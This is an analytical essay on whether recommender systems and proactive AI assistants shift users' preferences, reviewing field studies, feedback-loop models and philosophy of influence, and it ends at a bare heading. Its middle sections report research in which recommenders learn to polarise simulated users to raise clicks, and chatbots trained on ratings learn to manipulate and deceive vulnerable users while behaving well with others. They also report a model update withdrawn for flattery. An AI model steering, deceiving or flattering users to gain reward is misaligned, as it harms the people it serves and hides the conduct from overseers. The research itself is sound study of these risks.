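*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment by a Chinese short-video platform, which kept tracking its users after the experiment ended. In it, 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform ranked these clips slightly higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. Each user got at most one boosted clip, because the boost ended once a clip had appeared in their feed.

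The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a clip, against 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more time overall. The increase in total use lasted about six weeks after the campaign, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

The campaign clearly changed behaviour, since the comparison group shows what would have happened without it, but it is much less clear whether it changed anyone's preferences. Luo and colleagues think it mainly changed the recommender. In their account, the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and it updated their feeds once the clips provided data on their reactions. The evidence is that the feeds stayed different after the boost ended. Over the next eight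 weeks, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher than in the comparison group and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. The categories that gained tended to be popular with people who already watched a lot of celebrity content.

This is plausible, but some of the numbers fit it poorly. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% after the campaign, about a seventh of the gain for games, which is surprising if the system had just discovered a hidden interest in celebrities. Perhaps it learned something simpler, such as what people like to watch at three in the morning. Luo and colleagues also report that the feed changed most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, as their theory predicts, but those differences are too small to rule out chance.

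In almost every category, users also became more likely to watch what the app showed them. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better choices of videos within each category, but a new habit of late-night scrolling would have much the same effect. They found no change in how long people watched live streams, which the campaign didn't affect directly. This is some evidence against the idea that users grew fonder of the app in general.

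The study shows why induced shifts are hard to measure on a platform that keeps learning. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but a week later they have different feeds, and the feeds still differ after the experiment ends. Any later difference in behaviour combines changes in the people with changes in what they see. To separate the two, the platform would have to give both groups the same feed for a while. The recommender also learns from everyone, so what it learns from one group can affect what it shows the other, as in ordinary tests of exploration, and make the measured effect too small.

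### Leaving a category on Amazon

Another approach measures how hard it is for people to move away from their old tastes. Rystrøm's *Quantifying Preference Manipulation* does this for Amazon with a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. Rystrøm describes it as the effort a user must make to signal that their preferences have changed, and calculates it from how quickly the user's apparent preference for a category moves from one threshold to another. Someone who loses interest in crime novels but has to rate many other books before the change registers has a high barrier.

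Rystrøm analysed more than 50,000 Amazon users and concludes that it became harder for them to change their preferences. The barrier to changing them grew by 1.8% a year, which would come to about 20% over a decade. The trend is far too strong to be chance, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of it Amazon's recommender caused. Amazon's catalogue and its customers' rating habits may also have changed over those years.

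The sample is also limited. As Rystrøm acknowledges, the measure can be calculated only for people who rated several items in the same category within a set period, which excludes occasional customers and everyone who never posts ratings. The measure also requires that a person's preferences changed. If a recommender kept someone in one category permanently, that person would face the highest barrier but would not appear in the data.

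### Feedback loops in theory

Field studies usually last only weeks, so much of what researchers believe about long-run effects comes from mathematical models and simulations. To build these, researchers have to assume a rule for how people's tastes respond to what they see.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a rule in which people move toward content they enjoy and away from content they dislike. If $p_t$ is a person's preferences and $q_t$ is an item, both written as arrows of length 1, then

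$$\tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta_t\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t,$$

after which the model shrinks or stretches the result back to length 1. The step size $\eta_t$ sets how impressionable the person is. With a step size of 0.2, someone whose tastes point 60 degrees away from an item will be about 55 degrees away after seeing it once. Someone who starts at 120 degrees, and so dislikes the item, moves to about 125. At exactly 90 degrees they are indifferent, and the item has no effect however often they see it.

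*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), written largely at Facebook, adds a recommender that learns. The recommender gives each item a score and converts the score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item. The main assumption is that users are always slightly more extreme than the system predicts, liking items with positive scores a bit more than predicted and items with negative scores a bit less.

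Suppose the system predicts a 62% chance that someone will like a kind of video. For a fairly impressionable user, the paper's formula puts the true chance at 79%. Once the system updates its prediction to match, the true chance rises to 85%, and after another round it is 86%. The increases get smaller but never stop. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the catalogue, user and system could settle only at the point where every score is zero, and that they move away from that point if they start anywhere else.

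The proof is correct, but the paper assumes the drift and doesn't measure it. The model defines the user's true preference by its distance from the system's prediction, so whenever the prediction moves up, the preference moves ahead of it. The model doesn't cover a person whose tastes stayed the same while the system learned them, and in that case the prediction and the preference could settle.

The same paper also reports a Facebook experiment that tested a remedy. The researchers picked people if more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week contained borderline nudity. For three weeks, the system cut the scores of such videos by 90% for about 37,000 of these people and left the scores unchanged for another 37,000. The first group saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. One might have expected interactions to fall if the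 earlier feed had given these people a strong taste for such videos. The result fits at least as well with the system having overestimated how much they liked the videos.

Both models also explain little about how a suggestion could create a new taste, which is the case that matters most for proactive assistants. They describe how existing tastes become stronger. If Mara is completely indifferent to pottery, a pottery class by itself has no effect on her taste for it under either rule, because the drift is zero when the liking is zero. She could come to like pottery only through its resemblance to something she already likes.

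The model in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025) includes confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever fits one's existing views, and lets friends influence each other's recommendations. The paper concludes that recommendations will inevitably narrow and users will become more similar. But its proofs require particular settings, including no influence from friends. The model also uses one list of numbers both for what a user likes and for the system's estimate of what the user likes, so a change in the list doesn't show whether the user's preferences changed or the estimate did.

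### Two data sets and two conclusions

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) took real purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music site Last.fm, then simulated two more years of choices with eight different recommenders. At every choice, a simulated person either picked from the recommender's top 20 or chose unaided. The researchers varied how often people followed the recommender, from never to always, and retrained it every month.

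In one study, the similarity between two people was the number of items both had chosen divided by the number that at least one of them had chosen. Two shoppers who each bought ten things, with two in common, score $2/18$, or 0.11. If they have four in common, they score $4/16$, or 0.25. On the Amazon data, average similarity more than doubled for three of the eight recommenders as people went from never following them to always doing so. On the Last.fm data, the largest increase was about 15%, and one recommender made people slightly less similar.

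The catalogues probably explain much of this difference. The Amazon shoppers chose among 1,448 fairly broad items, such as coffee, while the Last.fm listeners chose among 9,254 artists. A thousand people can converge on coffee much more easily than a few hundred can converge on the same band. With one of the three recommenders that made shoppers more alike, coffee purchases were 36% higher when people followed its recommendations 80% of the time rather than 20%, while purchases of every other item in the researchers' example fell.

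Last.fm listeners who followed recommendations more often ended the two years with more varied individual listening, but everyone's listening became less varied during that period. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the increase in variety is illusory and that feedback loops narrow people's consumption over time.

The two findings use different baselines. The first compares people who follow the recommender with people who don't, so its baseline is life without the system. The second compares people with themselves at the start, so its baseline is their initial behaviour. The narrowing occurred at every rate of following the recommender, including zero, so recommendations can't have been necessary for it. It probably comes from the rule for unaided choices, which takes 40% of the options from what the person already consumes most and another 40% from what is popular with everyone. By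 the definition of an induced shift, the recommender increased variety in this simulation, and the people in it would have narrowed anyway. (For some recommenders, the extra variety came from spreading attention more evenly over familiar artists and not from finding new ones.)

An earlier paper by the same team shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used much the same model on Amazon data alone and reported that the feedback loop makes individuals' purchases more diverse. Four months later their main finding was the opposite, largely because they had begun to look at change over time.

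Other disagreements in this field have similar causes. Some studies measure what a system shows, others measure what people choose, and hardly any measure what people like. The simulated shoppers have histories that affect their next choice, but no tastes that can change in any deep sense. Shoppers may fill similar baskets because they have similar tastes or because the shop shows everyone the same products. A simulation that assumes people drift toward what they see will produce drift. It can still be useful for comparing recommenders, but the drift isn't evidence that real people's tastes change this way.

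### What a decisive study would need

To determine how far an assistant shifts people's preferences, a study would have to measure those preferences before the first suggestion. Choices on the platform aren't enough, because the platform affects what people can easily choose. Researchers could ask participants to rank activities, or give them a small budget to spend on options from a list the assistant didn't help write, and repeat this at intervals with new items.

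Researchers would then need to assign participants randomly to groups. One group would get the normal assistant, and another would get a version that only answers requests. A third would get suggestions drawn at random from a fixed list, such as all the evening classes in town, and a fourth could get the same list on paper. Comparing these groups would separate the effects of information, of getting suggestions at all, and of the way the assistant picks them. The assistant would have to learn separately within each group so that what it learned from one didn't affect how it treated another.

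The study would also have to run for a long time. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen note that earlier experiments had nudged listeners away from their usual music, but only within a single session, and new tastes often take time to develop. They therefore followed listeners over a longer period. A study of assistants should go further and include some months in which every group has the same plain assistant. If the groups still differ after those months, neither the current suggestions nor the current convenience of booking can explain the difference.

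Such a study would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small average difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Even if half of the participants dropped out, starting with 3,200 per group would be enough, far fewer than the million Netflix had. The hard parts are asking people about their preferences, leaving some of them without suggestions for a year, and getting a company to allow it. Researchers would also have to compare how spread out preferences became in each group, because if an assistant pushed half its users toward pottery and the other half equally far away from it, the average shift would be zero. They should also record what people gave up, since a questionnaire about pottery wouldn't show that someone had quit a choir.

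A study like this could give the odds that the suggestions caused Mara's devotion to pottery, but it couldn't reveal what she would have done without them. Suppose that a year later, 120 of every 1,000 people with the normal assistant are devoted to pottery, compared with 20 of every 1,000 whose assistants only answered requests. At least 100 of those 120 would be devoted to it because of the suggestions. The odds would be at least five to one that Mara is one of them, unless something in her past, like an old message saying she missed working with her hands, makes her different from the rest.

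## Why a system may steer users toward predictable wants

An assistant that changed people's tastes at random would push some users toward pottery and others away from it. The usual worry about proactive assistants is that the changes will lean one way, toward whatever the system can most easily predict or satisfy. Such steering doesn't require anyone to intend it. The argument has four premises:

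1. The system earns reward when users accept its suggestions.
2. Its suggestions affect what users will want later.
3. Some wants are easier to predict or satisfy than others, so users who have them accept more.
4. Training finds policies that earn more reward, including policies that work by changing users.

If all four are true, training will tend to produce a system that moves users toward the easy wants, even if the system has no concept of a preference. If people who get suggestions of weekly classes accept more suggestions over the following months, training will favour suggesting classes, whatever the reason people accept more.

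### Where the argument comes from

In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, popularised the argument that an algorithm built to maximise clicks on social media does best by changing people so that their clicks become more predictable. Russell wrote that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and held such algorithms partly responsible for the resurgence of fascism. Russell's later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls content selection on social media perhaps the clearest example of why people should shape technology and not the other way round.

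Russell makes one claim about incentives and another about recent history. The first has much better support.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Its designers probably want only the first. A system can change the data it later receives without doing anything wrong. A good collision alarm, for example, is meant to make crashes rarer.

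Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that lead to more reward. A recommendation can affect a user's interests and so their later clicks, which determine the reward. If a system can raise its reward by changing users' interests, it can learn to tamper with users in this way. To decide whether a system has learned to do so, they ask whether the same training would have produced a different policy, or way of choosing recommendations, if recommendations had no effect on what users want.

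That comparison is possible only in a simulation, so the researchers built one. A recommender offers a simulated user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward for every click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Articles from the opposing side make users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on a 2018 study of real social media users, in which exposure to opposing views sometimes increased polarisation.

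The recommender learned a policy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested what the user would click on. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles. They rarely clicked on these, but seeing them strengthened their preference for left-wing articles. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing articles and got more clicks as a result. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists couldn't be polarised under the simulation's rules, and the recommender mostly showed them what they already liked.

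A much simpler policy than the polarising one earned similar rewards. It picked articles at random for the first ten recommendations, then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because training kept producing the polarising policy even though a mostly harmless one did about as well. But it is also reassuring, since a company that ruled out the polarising policy would have lost very few clicks.

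### Easier to predict and easier to satisfy

Suppose that each evening a user is in the mood for only one of singing, pottery, films and walks, and that each is equally likely. An assistant that can't tell which, and makes one suggestion per evening, will be right 25% of the time. If, after a year of suggestions, the user is in the mood for pottery on 70% of evenings and for each of the others on 10%, the assistant can be right 70% of the time by always suggesting pottery.

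The assistant's score has nearly tripled, but the user may be no better off. They do what they feel like every evening, just as they did before the change, because they ignore suggestions that don't suit them. They have gained a little convenience and lost some variety. The assistant could also have reached 70% by guessing the user's mood better, perhaps from the weather or how late they had worked, and the user would then still like all four activities equally.

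Which way an assistant steers users, if it does, depends on what it is rewarded for. An assistant rewarded for accepted suggestions gains nothing by narrowing the tastes of someone who would happily do anything it suggests, even if nobody could guess what that person would have picked unaided. Someone who refuses everything is perfectly predictable but earns the assistant no reward. If the reward were for accurate predictions, as in Krueger and colleagues' example, the person who refuses everything would be an ideal user.

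People can also become easier to satisfy by lowering their standards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat more healthily. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, which it can raise more by soothing her worries about her health than by constantly encouraging better habits. As a result, she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it.

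A system can underserve people with unusual tastes even if it doesn't change what anyone wants. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, studies a recommender that is designed only to give people what they like but has unreliable evidence about what that is. Suppose 10% of listeners prefer choral music and 90% prefer pop, and the evidence about each listener is right 80% of the time. The evidence will suggest choral music for 26% of listeners, including 8% who prefer it and 18% who prefer pop. Pop is still the better guess for this group, so the recommender plays pop to everyone. It could satisfy the choral listeners just as easily if it could reliably identify them.

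(Haupt claims that the minority's music gets no more than its fair share whenever the errors are symmetric, which is too strong. If the evidence is right 95% of the time, the recommender plays choral music to 14% of listeners. With bell-shaped errors, however, the minority's share does shrink as the evidence gets worse.)

If a system were scored on how often users accept its suggestions, these choral listeners would seem hard to please. If it could change their tastes, it could raise its score by turning them into pop fans, although better evidence of what they already like would raise it just as well.

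### A reward that depends on a changing person

Reinforcement learning normally uses one fixed reward function, $R(s, a, s')$, which scores taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and ending up in situation $s'$. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects how they judge what happens. Each action can change both the situation and $\theta$. The same person may therefore score the same action differently before and after $\theta$ changes, and the designer has to decide which score to use.

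The real-time objective scores each step by the person as they are at that step:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $H$ is the horizon. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks already use something close to this objective, because today's click comes from today's user. (One could instead use the person's original preferences, or their final ones, which cause problems of their own.)

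An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective makes $\theta$ develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. The definition includes changes that are only side effects, and it doesn't imply that the influence is bad, since a good piano teacher would also have an influence incentive.

In the paper's main example, a recommender can either do nothing or show Bob conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal when the system does nothing. Normal Bob and conspiracy-theorist Bob score the system's actions as follows.

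| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The first conspiracy video earns $-100$ because the original Bob judges it, and each later one earns $100$ because the new Bob does. Over $H$ steps, showing conspiracy theories throughout earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$, while doing nothing throughout earns $10H$.

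| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The system therefore gets more reward by influencing Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead. The original Bob did not want to see this content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. The real-time objective gives that preference almost no weight because it uses the original Bob's preferences to evaluate only one step.

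A defender of the objective could argue that the system may have done Bob a favour, because the new Bob really is happier. This argument is much less convincing in another example from Carroll and colleagues.

| | System does nothing | System influences the person |
|---|---|---|
| Person before the change | 5 | 0 |
| Person after the change | 25 | 20 |

Both versions of this person would rather the system did nothing, but the real-time objective rewards influence because the changed person gives everything a higher score. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the person for nine steps and stopping on the last earns $0 + 8 \times 20 + 25 = 185$. An assistant trained on star ratings would have the same incentive if it could turn strict raters into generous ones.

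### What a longer horizon does

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about simple cases in which the person has two possible states, the system can move them from the first to the second but never back, and the effect of every action is certain. If the changed person would yield more reward per step in the long run than the system could ever get from the unchanged one, then every best policy changes the person whenever the time horizon is long enough.

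The reason is that the system pays for the change once and then benefits from it at every later step. If changing someone costs 50 units of reward and brings in an extra half a unit a day, it has paid for itself after 100 days. A larger cost or a smaller benefit only lengthens the wait. (Bob's case isn't strictly covered, since he recovers when the system does nothing, but the arithmetic is much the same.)

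But real users may not stay for a "sufficiently long" time. If the average user leaves after 60 days, the change brings in 30 units on average, less than the 50 units the system gives up to make it.

With clickbait, by contrast, a longer horizon removes a bad incentive. Suppose an honest headline has a 50% chance of getting a click and a misleading one 70%, but a reader who has seen a misleading headline has only a 20% chance of clicking on anything afterwards. With a horizon of one step, the misleading headline gets more clicks. With a horizon of two, starting with it gets an expected $0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9$ clicks, while an honest headline followed by a misleading one gets $0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2$. For longer horizons, the best policy is to be honest until the last step and then mislead, a flaw shared by Carroll and colleagues' version of the example.

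According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that the same change could make other kinds of influence worthwhile, such as encouraging addictive use, which takes many steps to establish. No single horizon is safe for every kind of influence, because a longer horizon gives a system time to carry out more kinds of influence and gain reward from them, but also makes it account for delayed harm to its own reward.

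If Mara's assistant were built to maximize its reward over a year, it might have an incentive to make her evenings more regular, but it would also lose reward if she came to resent the class and turned the suggestions off.

### Whether short-sighted systems avoid the problem

Limiting every system to a planning horizon of one step would remove the incentive in Bob's case, as long as he isn't already a conspiracy theorist. It wouldn't help with clickbait, or with an assistant that flatters people to get a good rating for a single reply.

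It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimising. Carroll and colleagues report that in 2016 YouTube's recommender optimised how long people would watch during a whole session. Such a system chooses only the next video, picking the one with the longest predicted session, but that prediction depends on everything the viewer will see afterwards. Each time the company retrains the predictor on data from the latest policy, the system can get slightly better at choosing videos that lead to long sessions. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, repeating this process leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session. In practice, prediction errors and changes in what people watch would weaken the effect. An assistant that picks whichever suggestion makes a user most likely to renew their subscription may similarly be optimising much further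 ahead than it appears to be.

Krueger and colleagues found that the training method can also undo short-sightedness. In their test, a system repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round. A system trained only on its immediate reward should always defect. Defecting is the desired result here because cooperating means giving up reward now for more later, and a system could gain from changing its users in the same way.

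Systems trained in the ordinary way passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this addition, the systems often learned to cooperate. Those that had cooperated in the previous round had higher scores when the best were picked, so selection favoured them even though each system was learning only from its immediate reward.

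Another common method, Q-learning, sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, the system kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it often received the benefit of cooperating in the previous round. Its estimates credited that benefit to the current choice.

Companies do something like population-based training by hand when they try several versions of a product and keep the one with the best results after a month. Even if each version of an assistant is trained only on whether users immediately accept its suggestions, one that happens to make users more predictable may win the comparison without anyone at the company knowing why.

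As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues kept moving the systems between copies of the environment, so that each system's efforts to shape the future mostly benefited another. This worked well in the simple tests but not in their more realistic simulation of a news service. With a personal assistant, it would mean regularly switching each user to a different system, which would be awkward because people value the assistant for knowing them.

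### Users who resist or leave

People can ignore suggestions, argue with them or react against them, which makes them harder to influence. Their preferences may also be hard to change, like those of the centrists in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation. A system that learned from such users would try to match their preferences rather than change them.

Leaving the service is a stronger defence, but its effect depends on how the system is rewarded. Suppose a service makes one suggestion a day to each of 100 users. Half of them accept 80% of suggestions and the other half accept 30%, so the service gets 55 acceptances a day, a rate of 55%. If the pickier half leaves, the rate rises to 80% but the number of acceptances falls to 40 a day. A system rewarded for the rate would gain by driving these users away, while one rewarded for the number of acceptances would lose.

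In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, the system was scored on how accurate its predictions were. Seeing an article on a topic made users more interested in that topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed more and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method made them stronger, and only among systems that were already more than 60% accurate.

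Counting total acceptances would mostly remove the incentive to drive people away. It would do little to prevent gradual changes in what users want if they don't notice the changes or are happy with them, since they have no reason to leave. An assistant that already handles someone's mail and calendar is also harder to leave than a news site.

### How much of this happens in practice

The experiments with slanted writing assistants showed that suggestions can affect what people think, at least for a while. Some wants are also clearly easier to predict or satisfy than others. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that training real systems will produce policies that exploit these facts.

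An assistant may not learn to steer users this way, partly because a single suggestion probably has a tiny effect on a person's lasting tastes. A system can usually gain far more by showing people what they already like, and in noisy data that gain could easily hide the benefit of changing their tastes. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, the system had only three possible actions and 30 steps, and it could repeat the simulation as often as necessary. An assistant that can suggest anything would have to find a useful sequence of suggestions among vastly more possibilities, while its users' lives kept changing for other reasons.

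Large companies have enough data to detect very small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in later acceptances from 60% to 60.1%, a company would need about 3.8 million users in each of two groups, and the largest services have hundreds of times as many. But the company would first have to find something to test, and a month-long sequence of suggestions that makes people more predictable is much harder to find than a better headline.

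Direct evidence from deployed recommenders is scarce. Kasirzadeh and Evans say their simulation shows that tampering can occur, but reveals less about how it would look in a real system. Carroll and colleagues also leave open whether real recommenders learn to influence users harmfully over the long term. The preference shifts simulated in 2022 don't settle the question, because the researchers built in the opportunity to cause them. Russell's claim that such algorithms helped to bring back fascism goes far beyond this evidence.

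There is more evidence about language models trained on user feedback. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to get good ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative replies. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to spot in an average score. Extra safety training and filtering out bad replies helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. The models were small by today's standards and the users weren't real, but the experiment supports the premise that training will produce such a policy if the reward favours it.

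In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had weakened the signal that was limiting flattery. This is good evidence that rewarding approval can make an assistant worse in ways its makers didn't intend, but it isn't evidence of steering, since flattery can please people without changing what they want. Users also noticed the flattery almost immediately, whereas a slow change in their own tastes would be much harder to notice.

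### When someone pays for the suggestion

A company may also profit more from some wants than from others. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, has promised to keep people's conversations with Muse out of its advertising. This promise protects privacy and removes one motive for drawing out what people want. But it covers only the use of conversations, and Muse's suggestions could still earn Meta money through the commerce it is exploring.

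Commissions are one possible reason for a system to steer users. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, merchants paid a fee on each completed sale, and OpenAI said that the fee didn't influence which products ChatGPT showed. If a company did include commissions in the reward, they could easily change what an assistant suggests. Suppose Mara would accept a suggestion to go to a free choir rehearsal with probability 0.5 and one to take a pottery class with probability 0.3. If every acceptance earns a reward of 1, suggesting the choir has the higher expected reward. If the pottery studio also pays a commission worth 1, suggesting the class earns an expected $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$, which is more than the choir's 0.5.

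An assistant rewarded with commissions over a long horizon would also have reason to encourage tastes that cost money. Someone who loves walking may be very predictable and easy to please, but they rarely buy anything, so the assistant could earn more by interesting them in pottery or expensive boots. A "sponsored" label would help Mara judge the first suggestion, but not the later ones she welcomes because she has come to love pottery.

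Keeping commissions out of the reward might not stop an assistant from favoring profitable suggestions. If a company compares several versions and keeps the one that brings in the most revenue, it still selects for those suggestions, just as population-based training selected for cooperation. A promise that fees don't affect rankings would also need to cover how the company chooses between versions.

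Subscriptions give companies a better motive, because people tend to cancel a service that annoys them or wastes their money. But subscriptions also reward a company for making its assistant hard to do without, which may not make it more useful.

A company or government could also set out to change people's views on purpose. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to shift users' political beliefs. Sparr presents this as a future risk and doesn't claim that anyone is doing it or that current systems could. But deliberate steering avoids the main difficulty with accidental steering, which is that the system has to discover by chance that changing people increases its reward.

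## When influence on preferences is legitimate

Companies were creating wants and then satisfying them long before they used software to do it. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether this benefits people. Philosophers and lawyers have since proposed several ways to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence, and each works well in some cases and badly in others.

### Galbraith, Hayek and created wants

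In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith attacked the belief that a rich country should always produce more. The argument has four steps:

1. Producing more is important because it satisfies people's wants.
2. Satisfying a want doesn't show that production is important if the same production created the want.
3. In a rich country, much of production creates the wants it satisfies, because people want what their neighbours have and because companies advertise.
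4. Satisfying those wants therefore doesn't show that this production is important.

Galbraith imagines a man who wakes each morning to demons that give him a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. It makes sense to find him the shirts. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each shirt stirred them up further, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith also describes a campaigner who keeps raising money for hospital beds without noticing that the town's doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

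The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He accepts the third step and goes further, arguing that people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else by seeing what others make and enjoy. For example, nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen came from outside, and schools deliberately give children a taste for literature. If wants that come from production were unimportant, literature would be unimportant too, which Hayek considers absurd.

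This refutes Galbraith's claim that a want can be urgent only if it is "original with" the person who has it, but not the second step of the argument. The people the doctor ran over really need beds, but the doctor can't count the full beds as a service to the town. Similarly, Mara's pleasure in pottery is real, but an assistant can't prove that it helped her just by pointing out that it satisfied a want it had created.

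The assistant may still have done her good. Galbraith goes too far in saying that such goods would have zero utility without the effort to make people want them. Someone who learns to love Austen may be much better off than if they had never heard of her. To judge whether they are, we need a standard other than whether their want is satisfied.

Hayek also argues that no producer can "determine" what a consumer wants. Each producer tries, but so do its rivals, and other people's example influences the consumer more than any producer does. He concedes that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want.

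That concession matters more for an assistant than for a soap advertisement, which runs beside its competitors' and is the same for everyone who sees it. An assistant reads one person's mail, chooses which options to mention, observes the response and tries again, and nobody else sees any of this. Still, Mara's friends and choir also influence what she wants, and the slanted writing assistants shifted people's opinions without coming close to determining them. Hayek's defence holds reasonably well for today's assistants, but it gets weaker as more of a person's options reach them through a single system.

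### Four people whose wants changed

Mara never asked for a pottery class. Three other cases are useful for comparison.

Ravi asks his assistant for a daily Portuguese course so he can talk to his partner's parents. A year later he reads Portuguese novels, follows Brazilian football and has given up chess. His preferences have changed at least as much as Mara's.

Alice, from the paper by Carroll and colleagues on changing preferences, has health problems. She tells her assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some fast food. (In the version of her story described earlier, the assistant soothes her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly.)

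Leo likes football. His assistant suggests a free game of predicting scores, then a league with small prizes, then a free £5 bet, then a bet each weekend. He accepts every suggestion. Eight months later, he bets most evenings and loses £400 a month.

### Approval afterwards

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that makes people more likely to pick one option without removing any of the others. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein defends this standard in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* (2017) by dividing nudges into three groups.

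Some nudges help people do what they already wanted to do, as when a doctor texts reminders to a forgetful patient who is glad to get them. Others help with self-control, such as graphic warnings that get a smoker to quit after years of wishing to. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had some problem with self-control.

In the third group, the nudge creates the preference. If Mary's insurer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, she likes it and doesn't switch. The same happens if it enrols her in an expensive plan with good cover. She approves of either plan afterwards, so the insurer can't use her approval to choose between them. Sunstein accepts this and says someone then has to compare how well off she would be under each plan. The standard still excludes plans she would dislike.

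Sunstein's standard gives even less guidance about choices that change a person deeply. The philosopher L. A. Paul studies "transformative experiences", which both teach people what something is like and change their core preferences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Transformative Experience*). Having a child is the usual example. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein argue that the standard is indeterminate for such choices, because people might be happy whichever way they chose.

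The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), illustrates the problem through a person who prefers to stay childless but would come to love an adopted child. Suppose the government nudges this person into adopting. Asked later, they will say they are glad, but they will say so because the nudge changed their values, as the government knew it would.

By the standard of later approval, Ravi's course and Mara's pottery class are legitimate, since both people are pleased. Soothing Alice is legitimate too. Leo's answer depends on when somebody asks him, since he may be delighted after a lucky month but not when he adds up his losses. Asking people afterwards can therefore identify bad influence they come to regret, but not bad influence that leaves them content.

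One remedy is to ask what people would say if they had all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no irrational habits of thought. Pettigrew reads Thaler and Sunstein as already meaning this. It would help with Alice, who might be less content if she saw her blood tests. But it requires deciding which habits of thought are irrational, and experts disagree about that. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, adds that using people's "purified" preferences as the standard conflicts with the finding that people don't have a stable ranking of their options to purify. The remedy also doesn't help with Mara, who could know everything about the class and still be glad of it.

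### Agreement beforehand

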